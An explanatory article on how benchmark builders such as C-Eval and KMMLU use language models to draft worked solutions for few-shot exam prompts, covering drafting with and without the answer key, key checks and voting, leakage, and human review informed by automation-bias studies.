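# Model-written solutions as few-shot demonstrations in exam benchmarks: drafting, expert curation, cost, bias and leakage

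## What solved examples do in an exam benchmark, and why models came to write them

An exam benchmark is a set of exam questions with official answers that researchers use to measure how much a language model knows and how well it reasons. (A language model is a program that continues the text it receives; ChatGPT runs on one.) In many of these benchmarks, the model receives a few solved questions, called demonstrations, before each test question so that it has a pattern to follow. Some demonstrations give only the correct option, while others also include a rationale, a written step-by-step solution that ends in the answer. In recent years, several benchmark builders have had a strong language model draft the rationales, which people then select and correct.

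### Questions, key and splits

*C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) contains 13,948 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams in 52 subjects, from middle-school geography to the qualifying exam for physicians. Each question has four options, exactly one of them correct. A model's score is its accuracy, the percentage of questions it answers correctly. The headline figure averages accuracy over subjects, so a small subject counts as much as a large one. Random guessing scores 25% on average, so the 26.7% scored by Chinese-Alpaca-13B, a small open model of 2023, is hardly better than chance.

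Huang and colleagues randomly divided each subject's questions into development, validation and test splits. The development split holds five questions per subject, which serve as the demonstrations. Developers can tune their settings on the validation split, and the test split gives the final score. *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a Korean benchmark, has a similar layout, except that it also has a large training set and its builders released everything.

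| | C-Eval | KMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 52 | 45 |
| Development questions | 260 | 225 |
| Validation questions | 1,346 | none separate |
| Training questions | none | 208,522 |
| Test questions | 12,342 | 35,030 |
| Test answer key | private | public |

C-Eval keeps its test answers private, so developers submit predictions to a website that returns their accuracy. The answers to the development questions are public because those questions are only meant to serve as solved examples in the prompt.

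### One test question, three prompts

The prompt is the text the model receives. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of exams in Chinese and English, prints templates for the usual kinds of prompt, and the examples below follow them loosely. The test question is invented, and the demonstration is adapted from a physics question in C-Eval.

A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations:

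> Which of these is a unit of force? (A) joule (B) newton (C) watt (D) pascal. Among A to D, the answer is:

A few-shot prompt with answers only puts solved questions in front (one here, usually five):

> Here are the answers to some exam questions. Which of these energy sources is renewable? (A) oil (B) coal (C) nuclear fuel (D) sunlight. The answer is D. Which of these is a unit of force? (A) joule (B) newton (C) watt (D) pascal. The answer is:

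A few-shot prompt with rationales adds the working:

> Here are the answers to some exam questions. Which of these energy sources is renewable? (A) oil (B) coal (C) nuclear fuel (D) sunlight. Explanation: Oil and coal are fossil fuels, and the Earth holds a limited stock of nuclear fuel. Sunlight arrives every day, however much of it people use. The answer is D. Which of these is a unit of force? (A) joule (B) newton (C) watt (D) pascal. Explanation:

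The model continues the text in all three cases. The natural continuation is a letter after the first two prompts, and an explanation followed by a letter after the last. In the last case, a small program searches the output for the letter. Unlike training, the demonstrations don't change the model, and they affect its output only while they are in the prompt.

Solved examples show the model what format to answer in. Huang and colleagues chose five-shot testing because a model without instruction tuning (extra training in carrying out requests) may have the ability that an exam measures and still fail to follow a bare instruction. Examples with rationales also lead the model to write out some working before it chooses an answer letter, but they take up a lot of room. In some C-Eval subjects, the five worked solutions exceeded the maximum input length of some 2023 models, so Huang and colleagues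 dropped demonstrations until the prompt fitted.

A tester can also skip demonstrations and just instruct the model to reason, typically with the phrase "Let's think step by step". This is enough for many newer models. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) uses prompts for MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two difficult exam benchmarks, that only tell the model to reason and then finish with the letter of its answer in a fixed phrase. Demonstrations were close to standard in 2022 but are now one of several options.

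### Where the rationales came from

Few-shot prompting became popular with GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. Their demonstrations were plain pairs of input and output, and the method worked poorly on tasks that need reasoning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the reasoning to the demonstrations. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. Instead of giving only the answer, 11, the demonstration first works out that the two cans hold six balls and that five plus six is 11. They called this written reasoning a chain of thought (another name for a rationale) and the method chain-of-thought prompting. It more than doubled the largest models' scores on a set of school maths problems, but placing the reasoning after the answer worked about as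 poorly as leaving it out.

Wei and colleagues wrote their demonstrations by hand, which was not much work. They used the same eight worked problems for four maths benchmarks. For a fifth, which was multiple-choice, they took four questions with solutions from its training set. They judged that writing rationales takes minimal effort for prompting but could take a prohibitive amount for training a model, which needs far more of them. They mentioned synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates, as a way around this.

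Writing prompts takes more work on a benchmark with dozens of subjects, each with its own demonstrations. MMLU, the English exam benchmark that C-Eval and KMMLU imitate, has 57 subjects. Its standard prompts had five solved questions per subject, with answers but no working. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) needed rationales for the science and engineering subjects to test Minerva, Google's model for technical problems. For the mathematical subjects, they reused problems from MATH, a competition dataset with published solutions, and rewrote them as multiple-choice questions. For the other technical subjects, they added step-by-step solutions to the five standard questions.

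Later in 2022 Hyung Won Chung and colleagues, also at Google, used a set of rationales covering all of MMLU, five per subject. Son and colleagues took this set as their pattern for KMMLU. It is only partly clear who wrote it. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), which reused the prompts, says that the ones for science, technology, engineering and mathematics originated with Lewkowycz and colleagues. The origin of the others, including those for law, history and medicine, is less clear. Son and colleagues credit Chung's team with devising the set, but the team could have done so with a model's help. It would therefore be rash to assume that the MMLU rationales were written entirely by humans and to contrast them on that basis with the machine-made ones in C-Eval and KMMLU.

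### Why builders turned to models

Five demonstrations per subject come to 260 rationales for C-Eval and 225 for KMMLU. A diligent person could write that much in a few weeks, but no one person knows enough about all the subjects. Of C-Eval's 52 subjects, 25 are at college level and 12 at professional level, so 185 of the 260 rationales go beyond school material. The subjects include tax accounting, fire engineering, veterinary medicine and plant protection. Someone who can explain the tax question is probably the wrong person to explain the veterinary one, so a benchmark builder who wanted specialists throughout would have to find several dozen of them and ask each for five short paragraphs.

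KMMLU is harder still in this respect. Most of its questions come from Korean licence tests, in fields such as gas technology, aviation maintenance and nondestructive testing. By Son and colleagues' counts, about 70% of the 243,777 questions in their full collection come from exams that require at least two years of experience, and nearly 7,000 come from exams that require nine or more. They write that "the ideal solution might be to invite experts for each test", but cite resource constraints for not doing so. Instead, they had GPT-4 and the Korean model HyperCLOVA X draft the rationales. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 draft theirs with the correct answers in view, and present machine drafting followed by human revision as a way to get high-quality explanations. Only Son and colleagues explicitly argue from cost.

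GPT-4, which drafted the solutions, was the strongest model in both studies, yet with answer-only prompts it scored 68.7% on C-Eval and 59.95% on KMMLU. On its own, it would therefore get roughly a third of the questions wrong, or more. The development questions in KMMLU may well be easier, because Son and colleagues filled the test split with the questions on which human candidates did worst. Even so, the builders needed to check the drafts before using them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so errors in the drafts are less of a worry for a benchmark built today from the same exams, though builders also tend to look for harder exams as models improve.

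The practice has also spread beyond exam benchmarks. *Sketch-of-Thought* (2025), a method for getting models to reason in fewer words, used Qwen-2.5-32B to generate candidate solutions. The researchers then picked by hand the three that best showed each of the three styles they wanted. The model was useful there for writing quickly in a prescribed style, and hardly for its expertise.

### The alternatives

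Hiring the experts is feasible when the benchmark stays within one profession. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's models on medical questions and introduced a medical version, Med-PaLM. A panel of qualified clinicians helped choose the best demonstrations and write the prompts, including the rationales. Each dataset got its own prompt, usually with five demonstrations for the consumer health questions and three or fewer where the prompt also had to include a research abstract. This is close to the best case for hiring experts, because the project had only a handful of datasets, needed one kind of expert, and was run by a company that could afford a panel of clinicians. A university group with 45 or 52 unrelated subjects has none of these advantages.

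Some exams and question collections come with published solutions, which are a cheaper source of demonstrations but vary in quality and purpose. Several of the medical datasets that Singhal and colleagues used already contained explanations or long reference answers, but they left these aside. They said that the answers came from inconsistent sources, often automated tools or non-clinicians such as librarians, and that nobody had designed them as a standard for grading long answers. Only the inconsistency matters much for demonstrations, because a set of them should show the model one recognisable way of working.

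Zhong and colleagues used all of these sources in a single benchmark, AGIEval. For the two math tasks, drawn from AQuA-RAT and MATH, they used the datasets' existing rationales. (The MATH problems are the same ones that Lewkowycz and colleagues had put in their prompt, so several later benchmarks can end up using examples that one team chose.) For the eleven tasks from the Chinese college entrance exam and the American SAT, they collected annotations from experts. For the remaining seven, on logic, Chinese law and the American law school admission test, ChatGPT wrote the explanations from the questions and their correct answers. A single average over all twenty tasks in the rationale setting therefore mixes three kinds of demonstration. If the tasks with ChatGPT's explanations showed a smaller benefit than the others, the cause could be the explanations, but it could equally be the difference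 in subject matter.

### Correct, useful, safe

People who worry about model-written demonstrations often have one of three different concerns, and evidence about one helps little in judging the others.

One question is whether the rationales are correct. Someone who knows the subject has to check this, because bad reasoning can still lead to the answer in the key. Wei and colleagues looked at 50 solutions in which a model had reached the right final answer to school maths problems, and found two that had done so by coincidence. Such coincidences should be more common when there are only four options. Benchmark scores won't reveal the problem either. Lewkowycz and colleagues, for example, counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer matched, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

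The effect of rationales on scores has to be tested, and it may not depend on whether they are correct. A model may take little from a demonstration except its layout, in which case a mistake in the reasoning could be harmless. Human revision doesn't guarantee a benefit either. On C-Eval, ChatGPT scored 54.4% with answers only and 50.0% with the revised rationales in the prompt.

The remaining worry is that demonstrations give away test answers. Exam boards reuse their questions. Son and colleagues filtered out about a third of the 371,002 questions they had gathered from the web, largely because so many were near-repeats from one exam season to the next. If one copy of a near-repeat ends up in the development split and the other in the test split, even a clear and correct explanation of the first does damage, because it gives the model the answer to the second.

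## Drafting the solutions with a model

A benchmark builder who uses a model to draft solutions must decide whether to show it the official answers. In answer-given drafting, the model sees the question and the official answer and writes an explanation connecting them. In answer-blind drafting, it sees only the question and has to find the answer itself. C-Eval gave GPT-4 the answers, while KMMLU withheld them. This choice largely determines which mistakes end up in the drafts and which of them a reviewer is likely to notice.

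### C-Eval: explaining a known answer

Huang and colleagues began GPT-4's prompt with five human-written explanations as demonstrations. They then added an instruction to generate a correct and reasonable explanation, followed by the new question, its four options and the correct letter. In their printed example, the physics question about renewable energy, GPT-4's draft goes through the options one by one and ends with the letter D. The English translation below it ends with C, a slip that a program comparing the letters would catch. Three of the researchers then revised the drafts by hand.

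One of the finished explanations answers a high-school chemistry question about mixing a strong acid of pH 2 with a strong alkali of pH 13 at 25 °C. The mixture has a pH of 11, and the task is to find the ratio of acid to alkali by volume. The options are 11:1, 9:1, 1:11 and 1:9, and the answer key lists 9:1.

The acid contains 0.01 moles of hydrogen ions per litre, and the alkali contains 0.1 moles of hydroxide ions per litre. Each hydrogen ion neutralises one hydroxide ion, and at pH 11 the mixture still has 0.001 moles of hydroxide per litre left over. With x litres of acid and y litres of alkali, this means:

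(0.1y − 0.01x) / (x + y) = 0.001

The published explanation goes straight from this equation to 9:1. Multiplying out gives 0.1y − 0.01x = 0.001x + 0.001y, and collecting terms gives 0.099y = 0.011x, so x is nine times y. The answer is right, but the explanation skips collecting terms, where a student is most likely to go wrong. A sign error there gives 0.099y = 0.009x and a ratio of 11:1, which is option A.

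A model that already has the answer can write "solving gives 9:1" without solving anything. If the key had wrongly given A, the same setup followed by "solving gives 11:1" would have read just as smoothly. A strong model might object to a wrong key, but C-Eval didn't prompt it to. The main weakness of giving the model the answer is that it can write a plausible defence of a mistake in the exam, and nothing in the draft looks suspicious.

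In *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label KMMLU's entire test set and found faults in 7.66% of the questions. These included leaked answers, ill-posed or unclear questions, and garbled notation. If the development questions are faulty at the same rate, about 17 of KMMLU's 225 demonstrations use a faulty question. The actual rate may be higher or lower, and only some of these faults would make the answer key wrong or leave the question without a defensible answer.

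The practical advantage of answer-given drafting is that every question gets a draft that ends in the official answer, so reviewers can concentrate on the reasoning.

### KMMLU: forty attempts at each question

Son and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X in two ways, with a plain request to reason step by step and with the addition of web search. In the drafting prompt they print, they instruct the model to browse the web, write a detailed explanation in Korean and finish with the answer letter in a fixed phrase. The prompt doesn't identify the correct option.

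The researchers drew ten drafts for each combination of model and prompt, which made forty per question and 9,000 for the whole development split. Repeated runs produce different solutions because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Half of the drafts came from GPT-4, and the researchers entered its prompts by hand on the ChatGPT website. They applied majority voting, ranked the drafts by length and lack of repetition, and kept the top four. People then picked the best of the four and revised it where necessary.

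It isn't clear what the voting did. Majority voting (also called self-consistency) usually takes the answer that most samples reach and ignores the others. Son and colleagues still count forty rationales after this step, so the vote doesn't seem to have removed any. They don't say whether they dropped drafts whose answers didn't match the key, or how they weighed length against repetition. The 2025 conference version leaves the passage almost unchanged. If nobody compared the drafts with the key before the ranking, all four drafts selected for a hard question could have been wrong, and the reviewers would have had to write a solution themselves.

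Ranking the drafts by length is also questionable. A long draft can be useful if it discusses every option, but a draft can also be long because of padding, pasted search results or changes of mind. One KMMLU question is about the minimum distance that regulations require between an apartment block's outer wall and a road. A good explanation just states the rule, so it would rank near the bottom. The repetition filter helps with drafts that repeat themselves, but not with drafts that are wordy without being repetitive.

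Some evidence suggests that a demonstration's length should suit the question. In *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023) compared demonstrations of nine reasoning steps with hand-written ones of three or fewer on school maths. The longer ones raised accuracy on questions that needed many steps but lowered it on easy questions. The study used GPT-3-era models, and school maths differs from a licence exam, but the results give little support for always preferring the longest draft.

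The ranking may also have favoured one of the drafting models. If either GPT-4 or HyperCLOVA X habitually wrote longer rationales, most finalists would have come from that model. Son and colleagues don't report how many of the 225 published rationales each model wrote, which would help readers judge whether the demonstrations favour the model that drafted them.

### What a key check lets through

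If an answer-blind draft reaches the official answer, that is some evidence that its reasoning is sound. Answer-given drafts don't provide this evidence because the model has already seen the answer. A key check therefore keeps only the answer-blind drafts whose final answer matches the answer key.

With four options, however, many wrong solutions will match the key by luck. Suppose that the key is correct and that a model reasons soundly to the right answer on 60% of questions. On the rest, it guesses at random and writes an explanation for each guess. Out of 1,000 questions, the model solves 600 properly and guesses another 100 correctly. The key check keeps all 700, so about 14% of the kept drafts are unsound.

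A builder who needs a draft for every question will be tempted to retry those where the first draft failed. With up to ten attempts, a pure guesser picks the right letter at least once on 94% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The builder then keeps a draft for almost every question, and the share of kept drafts that are unsound rises to 39%.

| Per 1,000 questions | One draft each | Up to ten drafts, stopping at a match |
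|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts kept | 600 | 600 |
| Lucky guesses kept | 100 | 377 |
| Questions without a draft | 300 | 23 |
| Unsound share of kept drafts | 14% | 39% |

In this example, the model either understands a question or doesn't, so extra attempts add only lucky guesses. If it had an independent 60% chance of reasoning soundly on each attempt, the unsound share would stay at 14% however often the builder retried. Real models are somewhere in between. Retrying is fairly safe when the model makes careless slips, but much less safe when it lacks the knowledge, as it often will in a specialised licence exam.

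Builders also have a strong reason to retry. With one draft per question and a 70% match rate, all five development questions in a subject pass the check only 17% of the time, or in about 8 of the 45 subjects in a benchmark like KMMLU. The builder could replace the failed questions with ones the model can solve, but then the demonstrations would favour easy questions.

A wrong explanation can still end in the right letter. To illustrate testing with rationales, Huang and colleagues print a model's answer to a computer-architecture question about which value is stored at memory address 2500H. The question states that this address holds 3500H, so the solution is a single look-up. The model instead subtracts one address from another to get 1000H and adds this to 2500H, a meaningless calculation that happens to give the correct answer, 3500H.

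The error in a medical example is harder to spot. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write rationales for training questions, and they print one next to an expert's. The question asks which muscle can help correct a runner's fourth and fifth ribs, which are stuck in the exhaled position. The expert's rationale is that pectoralis minor, a chest muscle, is the only option that arises from the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4 chose the same muscle but wrote that it can push the ribs down during exhalation. The muscle actually lifts them when the shoulder blade is fixed, which is why it helps. GPT-4's draft would pass a check against the answer key, and a reader who knew no anatomy might well prefer it to the expert's because it is longer and seems to explain more.

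### What a majority vote adds

Majority voting needs no answer key. The hope is that sound solutions agree with each other while mistakes scatter.

This works better when the mistakes scatter. Suppose there are ten independent drafts, each with a 60% chance of being right. If all the wrong drafts give the same wrong option, the correct option wins 63% of the time, loses 17% of the time and ties 20% of the time, which is barely better than using a single draft. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options instead, the correct option gets the most votes 91% of the time.

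Exam questions are closer to the unfavourable case. Question writers choose wrong options to attract people who make a particular mistake, as with 11:1 in the chemistry question, and a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. The samples also aren't truly independent, because they come from one model with the same gaps in its knowledge. KMMLU's use of two models should help a little if their gaps differ. But Son and colleagues found that the scores of the models they tested rose and fell together across groups of questions, which suggests that similar questions are hard for these models.

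A vote also counts only letters, so two drafts that reach B by incompatible reasoning both support B. Voting is most useful when combined with the answer key. If thirty-five of forty drafts agree on C and the key lists A, either the drafts share an error or the key is wrong, and someone should check. Answer-blind drafting can therefore expose a bad question that answer-given drafting would have hidden, but only if the builder records the disagreements. A program that discards every mismatched draft without a record will lose correct solutions to wrongly keyed questions and keep any that reach the key's wrong answer.

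A builder can also combine the two methods. The model first drafts every solution without seeing the correct option, then redrafts the ones it got wrong with the correct option shown. The builder labels these redrafts so that reviewers read them more carefully. This costs little extra and keeps a record of which questions the model got wrong unaided, which C-Eval's procedure doesn't provide.

### Drafts written with web search

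For KMMLU's search-assisted drafts, GPT-4 used the browsing function of the ChatGPT website. To let HyperCLOVA X search, Son and colleagues gave it three examples of how to turn a question into a query for NAVER, a Korean search engine, and then put the top three results into its prompt. Search makes sense for questions about Korean regulations, because a model of that time could easily get a figure wrong without it. But search also weakens the claim that the model drafted its solution without seeing the answer, because it may return a web page with the exam question and its official answer.

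The prompt that Son and colleagues print for testing models also mentions a source. In their accounting example, the answer begins with a line about thinking step by step and consulting Wikipedia for information on accounting, and the tested model continues from that line. They describe no search tool in the test, so the model would have no way to consult Wikipedia.

This line is probably older than the search-assisted drafting, though it looks like a leftover from it. In the Hugging Face post *Failed to reproduce results with CoT on MMLU*, ShadowYing quotes the philosophy demonstrations from the MMLU set that KMMLU took as its pattern. All five contain the sentence "We refer to Wikipedia articles on philosophy for help," and KMMLU's line is nearly a translation of it. The wording also survives in *MMLU Pro*, a copy of MMLU-Pro's data on Hugging Face, in a demonstration about the pituitary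 gland whose question now has ten options. The expert's rationale in the rib example opens with a similar phrase about referring to authoritative sources.

Whoever first wrote the phrase may have meant it to prompt factual recall, and it may do so. But in a demonstration, it also sets a pattern of mentioning a source and then stating facts from memory. Readers could easily mistake those facts for quotations. A builder who uses search in drafting should therefore either remove such phrases or give the tested model a search tool.

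### Methods without human review

C-Eval and KMMLU both had people review their drafts. Prompting researchers have tried to skip this step, mainly because they wanted demonstrations for many tasks at little cost.

Auto-CoT, a method from 2022, groups similar questions into clusters and has a model write solutions to questions from different clusters, to vary the demonstrations. It uses no answer key, so wrong solutions can end up in the prompt.

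Shum and colleagues added a check against the answer key in their method, Automate-CoT. The model writes one draft per question, and a program discards those with the wrong answer until it has a pool of 100. It then tries out combinations of candidates on labelled questions and gradually favours those that make the correct answers more probable. Shum and colleagues state the assumption behind the check: "Generating correct reasoning is a necessary condition for generating correct answers." This is nearly true for a school maths problem whose answer could be any number, but it fails whenever the model guesses correctly on a question with four options. The arithmetic above therefore matters more for an exam benchmark than for many of the tasks the method was developed for.

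Sun, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thoughts Prompting with Iterative Bootstrapping in Large Language Models*, tried to correct the failed drafts. In their method, Iter-CoT, a program flags to the model that its answer is wrong and prompts it to think again, until the answer matches the key. The program then prompts the model for a clean write-up of the whole solution and checks the answer once more. On 7,473 school maths problems, the share of matching answers rose from 54.7% to 76.6% over six rounds.

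Telling a model that 48 is the wrong answer to an open-ended maths problem reveals very little about the right one. On a four-option question, each rejection eliminates one of the options, so a model that never repeats a rejected answer must reach the key by its fourth attempt, even if it understands nothing. The clean write-up then omits the failed attempts. On an exam benchmark, Iter-CoT would thus become an indirect form of answer-given drafting, with final drafts that look as though the model had found the answer unaided.

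| Procedure | Role of the answer key | What decides which drafts survive | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Model sees it before drafting | Manual revision | Yes |
| KMMLU | No stated role before review | Length and low repetition, then human choice | Yes |
| Auto-CoT | None | Variety of the questions | No |
| Automate-CoT | Filters the finished drafts | Key check, then trials on labelled questions | No |
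| Iter-CoT | Triggers another attempt | Key check after each attempt | No |

Sun and colleagues also tested a version for tasks without an answer key, in which GPT-4 judged whether an answer was correct. Its judgments were right 87.5% of the time. Exams come with a key, so the builder of an exam benchmark doesn't need a model to check final answers, but still lacks a reliable way to check the steps leading to them.

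### Drafting with newer models

All these procedures date from 2022 to 2024, and their drafting models made many mistakes that current models don't make. Hong and colleagues tested newer models on KMMLU-Redux, a set of 2,587 KMMLU questions left after they removed faulty and easy ones. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 81.14%. GPT-4 had scored 59.95% on the full set, which is presumably easier. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than o1.

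Under the same assumptions, a score of 81% means the model reasons soundly on about 75% of the questions and guesses on the rest. Checking single drafts against the answer key then leaves 8% of the accepted drafts unsound instead of 14%, and allowing up to ten attempts leaves 24% instead of 39%. Better models therefore reduce the problem a good deal, but repeated sampling is still a bad idea on questions they can't do.

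The drafts have also changed since 2023, when GPT-4 worked out its answer in the text it showed. A reasoning model does most of its work and reaches an answer before it writes a tidy solution for the reader. Even a blind draft is therefore partly an explanation after the fact, and it may leave out the dead ends, checks and eliminations that led to the answer. This matters little for a demonstration, which only has to be correct and clear, but it makes the draft weaker evidence of how the model solved the question.

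Hong and colleagues noticed that some reasoning models did worse with Korean prompts than with English ones, so they tried both and reported the better result. A builder who drafts solutions in English for this reason and then translates them will also need to check the translation.

Hong and colleagues needed no demonstrations because their default prompt was zero-shot, with an instruction to reason. They used GPT-4o for other tasks, such as labelling faulty questions and transcribing scanned exam papers, and people then reviewed its output. For a new benchmark meant only for instruction-tuned models, this may be a better use of a strong model than drafting demonstrations.

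If a builder still wants demonstrations, a better drafting model makes disagreements with the answer key more informative. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. A model that gets 70% of questions right will disagree with the key on roughly 312, and a reviewer who checks them all will find only 18 wrong keys (6%). The rest will be the model's own errors. A model that gets 97% right will disagree on about 49, of which 20 (40%) will have a wrong key.

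## Selecting and correcting the drafts

After a model drafts the solutions, someone has to decide which drafts go into the benchmark and what to change in them. Published accounts of this curation are brief. Son and colleagues describe it in four sentences for KMMLU. They selected and revised the drafts, and they also assigned two people to each question and reviewed the questions on which the two disagreed. Benchmark builders who want more detailed instructions for reviewers have to draw them from experiments on how people check a model's work, many of which were done in medicine.

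### A review in four steps

The reviewer first solves the question without looking at the draft or the answer key, and writes down an answer with a line or two of reasoning.

The reviewer then compares their own answer with the key. If the two differ, the reviewer checks their work for a slip and consults a textbook or the relevant regulation. If they still differ, the question itself is suspect, and editing the draft can't produce a good explanation if the key is wrong.

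The reviewer opens the draft only after solving the question, then checks that each step is true and follows from the question and the earlier steps. Having just solved the question helps a lot with this. For example, someone who has worked through C-Eval's question about mixing an acid and an alkali knows how easy it is to make a mistake when collecting terms, and will notice that the published explanation skips that part.

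Finally, the reviewer accepts the draft, edits it, rejects it or refers it to someone who knows the subject better. Without the option to refer, a reviewer who is unsure will probably accept the draft.

*TSNBench* (Debnath, Bujosa and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same four outcomes. The benchmark covers time-sensitive networking, a set of standards for networks in cars, aircraft and factories, where messages must arrive on time. Three models wrote 1,326 multiple-choice questions from research papers. Five experts, each with more than eight years in the field, marked the questions as "accept", "revise", "reject" or "doubtful". A doubtful question went to the other reviewers, who dropped it if they couldn't agree. The experts removed 387 questions (29%), leaving 939, and revised 185.

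However, these experts reviewed questions rather than rationales, because Debnath and colleagues asked their multiple-choice questions without any demonstrations. They also had enough questions to discard 29% of them. A builder with five development questions per subject can't discard questions so easily, and will more often edit a draft, request another or write the solution from scratch. Someone else should read any edit that changes the reasoning, because reviewers make mistakes too.

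### How a draft sways its reader

Several experiments suggest that it is a bad idea for reviewers to begin with the draft, even though solving every question first is slow.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations, for example by the reasons people gave for getting vaccinated. For one set of conversations, a majority of the workers who hadn't seen GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the labels it suggested. Among workers who had seen them, the share was between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against the assisted workers' labels, though its output hadn't changed. Such a task often has no single right label, so the result shows people adopting a model's labels, which isn't quite the same as missing its errors.

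However, doctors do miss errors. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had received 20 hours of training in using AI each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. Only about 70% of the doctors looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the gap might have been larger if all of them had.

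A reviewer who reads one good draft after another may also grow less careful. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

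Some evidence points the other way. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help, and they followed its wrong diagnoses only about 30% of the time. Evidently, people can read a model's reasoning and still use their own judgment. But GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it just named a diagnosis (75%). In the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step explanations made no significant difference.

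In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce the effect. All 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial didn't test the two aids separately, but the traffic light is probably more useful for curation because it points to particular drafts.

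Having the source at hand also helps reviewers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked a model's answers against a document. Those who also saw the model's explanation relied on its answers more, and caught fewer of its errors, than those who had only the document. Someone reviewing a question about building rules should therefore check the draft against the regulation itself.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives a less hopeful summary of earlier experiments, in which measures that make people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance but did not make people better at relying on advice when they should. Solving the question first is one such measure, so it may lead reviewers to reject some sound drafts as well as faulty ones. This is acceptable for demonstrations because the builder can replace a wrongly rejected draft with another, whereas a wrongly accepted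 one appears before every test question in its subject, about 780 on average in KMMLU.

### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer who answers the question before seeing the key provides an independent test of it. With C-Eval, the draft also has to be hidden until then, because it ends in the official answer letter. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts by attributes of the speaker, annotators also made their own judgments before seeing the model's. Seeing the model's judgments afterwards was still useful, because the model had sometimes caught things the annotators had overlooked.

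The name of the drafting model should stay hidden throughout. Four of KMMLU's authors worked at NAVER Cloud, and NAVER developed HyperCLOVA X, one of the two drafting models. Nothing suggests that they favoured its drafts, but hiding the names would remove the doubt. Telling reviewers that a draft came from a model does not keep them from accepting it too readily. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, some workers saw the heading "Suggested tags from AI" and others saw only "Suggested tags", and both groups adopted most of the suggestions.

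It is harder to say how many drafts a reviewer should see. Two drafts that contradict each other show where to look for an error. But a reviewer who has to pick the best of four may compare the drafts instead of checking any of them, and people's preferences are a poor guide to whether a solution is sound. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5's solutions and showed them to 50 people in several formats. People preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step solutions.

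Offering several answers doesn't necessarily make people more critical. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, some radiologists saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and when the first was wrong, they still followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Showing one draft is therefore a sensible default, with a second in reserve in case the reviewer rejects it. A builder who shows several should at least shuffle them.

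### Defects to look for

Reviewers need a list of defects to look for because people tend to find only what they are looking for. Son and colleagues checked all 35,030 KMMLU test questions by hand for copyrighted material and replaced 147. They noticed no other errors, but Hong and colleagues later found many faulty questions in the same test set.

The drafts in this table are invented:

| Defect | Draft | What is wrong |
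|---|---|---|
| False steps that cancel out | "36 km/h is 3,600 metres in 360 seconds, or 10 metres per second." | Both figures are ten times too small, so the answer is still right. |
| Invented fact or citation | "Section 12 of the Road Act sets the limit at 50 km/h." | The limit is right, but section 12 is about parking. |
| Answer restated | "Penicillin is correct because it is the right drug for this patient." | The draft gives no reason. |
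| Wrong option left unrefuted | "Bats and whales are mammals, so the penguin is the one that isn't." | The fourth option was a dolphin, and the draft ignores it. |
| Outdated rule | "High blood pressure begins at 140/90." | American guidelines lowered the threshold to 130/80 in 2017. |

Readers can be misled by an invented fact without noticing it. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had lay readers answer a question, read a model's rationale and then answer again. Only 15% to 18% of the rationales turned a wrong answer into a right one. One of these was for a question about whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a Black American cultural movement of the 1920s. The rationale said the movement began in the late 1600s, and this wrong date helped readers reach the correct answer, yes.

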